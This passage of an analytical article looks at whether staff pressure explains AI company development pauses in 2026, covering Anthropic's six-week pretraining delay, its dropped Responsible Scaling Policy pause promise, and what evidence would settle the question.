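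An unspoken risk that staff would quit explains Anthropic's delay better than it explains OpenAI's halts. No incident prompted the delay, and it gave worried employees part of what they wanted. But it also fits what Amodei had been saying since September. Hubinger quoted Amodei's essay approvingly and wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Because the chief executive and his alignment lead agreed in public, outsiders can't easily tell whether one persuaded the other. If Amodei did pause to keep his staff, he would also have good reason not to say so, because it would invite them to ask for more.

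### Anthropic's dropped promise

Anthropic's staff had a chance to protect a promised pause in February 2026. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported at the time.

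Anthropic did not restore the promise, whatever employees said inside the company. Shaya Zarkesh, who later criticised the change, stayed at Anthropic for about six months after it. We can learn little from Mrinank Sharma's resignation that same February, because his letter was so vague about the company.

The promise was hard for staff to defend. Anthropic was not pausing at the time, so dropping the promise didn't restart any training run, and nothing visible changed that day. Staff could only object to what the company might do later, if a model turned out to be dangerous and a rival was close behind. The change also came about the same week as the Pentagon's ultimatum over surveillance and autonomous weapons, when many employees probably wanted to support their managers.

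Amodei made a looser promise in November, when he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz saw no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build it safely, or of why the company would notice if it couldn't. The promise includes no test or date, so employees who thought it was time to stop would first have to show that the company believed it could not build AI safely.

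The six-week delay is much easier to protect. Employees will know whether pretraining has started, and they know which month it is due. This also makes a fake pause risky. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would expose such a trick. That seems likely if the trick were blatant, but less so if many employees believed the company's explanation. Outside evaluators may not be able to check whether a pause is real, because Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given them the full access they promised.

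Even so, staff could hold Anthropic only to the January date, because Amodei kept the power to decide whether safety work has progressed enough to end the delay.

### Employees who wanted to keep building

A pause can also drive away people who object to it. The public resignations of 2026 provide little evidence about them. Coxon, Robinson, Joe Benton and the two researchers who left Google DeepMind in October all wanted more caution or less military work, and researchers who object to a pause can leave quietly.

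The people most likely to leave for that reason are those whose work the pauses interrupted, such as Anthropic's 150 product engineers and the 100 or more capabilities staff it moved in the autumn. If many of them went to rivals over the following months, managers would have reason to think the pauses had lost them staff as well as time. Some may have welcomed the change, and Anthropic may have chosen people who did.

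### What would show that staff pressure was decisive

| Observation | What is known |
|---|---|
| Staff asked for a particular pause and said they would quit without it | Coxon and Robinson made no such demand, and Curi describes none |
| Managers' private messages give likely resignations as their reason | Not public; the investor's remark to Curi is the nearest thing |
| A pause followed protests, with no new incident to explain it | Anthropic's six-week delay, though Amodei already wanted to slow down |
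| The pause matched what staff had asked for | Partly, since some wanted training to stop altogether |
| Companies with similar incidents but quieter staff kept going | Google did, but its incidents were smaller |
| Managers kept a pause they wanted to end because staff objected | Not yet tested by the January date |

Private messages would be the best evidence of whether staff pressure produced the pauses. Elon Musk's lawsuit provided such evidence about the crisis of November 2023, and Hawley's investigation could do the same for the August pause if it obtains OpenAI's internal discussions of the Hugging Face attack. Those discussions might show that executives worried about which researchers would leave, or that they hardly mentioned the researchers.

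Anthropic's delay may provide evidence sooner. If, in January, the people working on security and alignment say they need another month, managers will have to choose between extending the delay and starting the run over their objections. By then Google will have had two more months to improve on its November model, so an extension will look like a bigger competitive risk than the original delay did.
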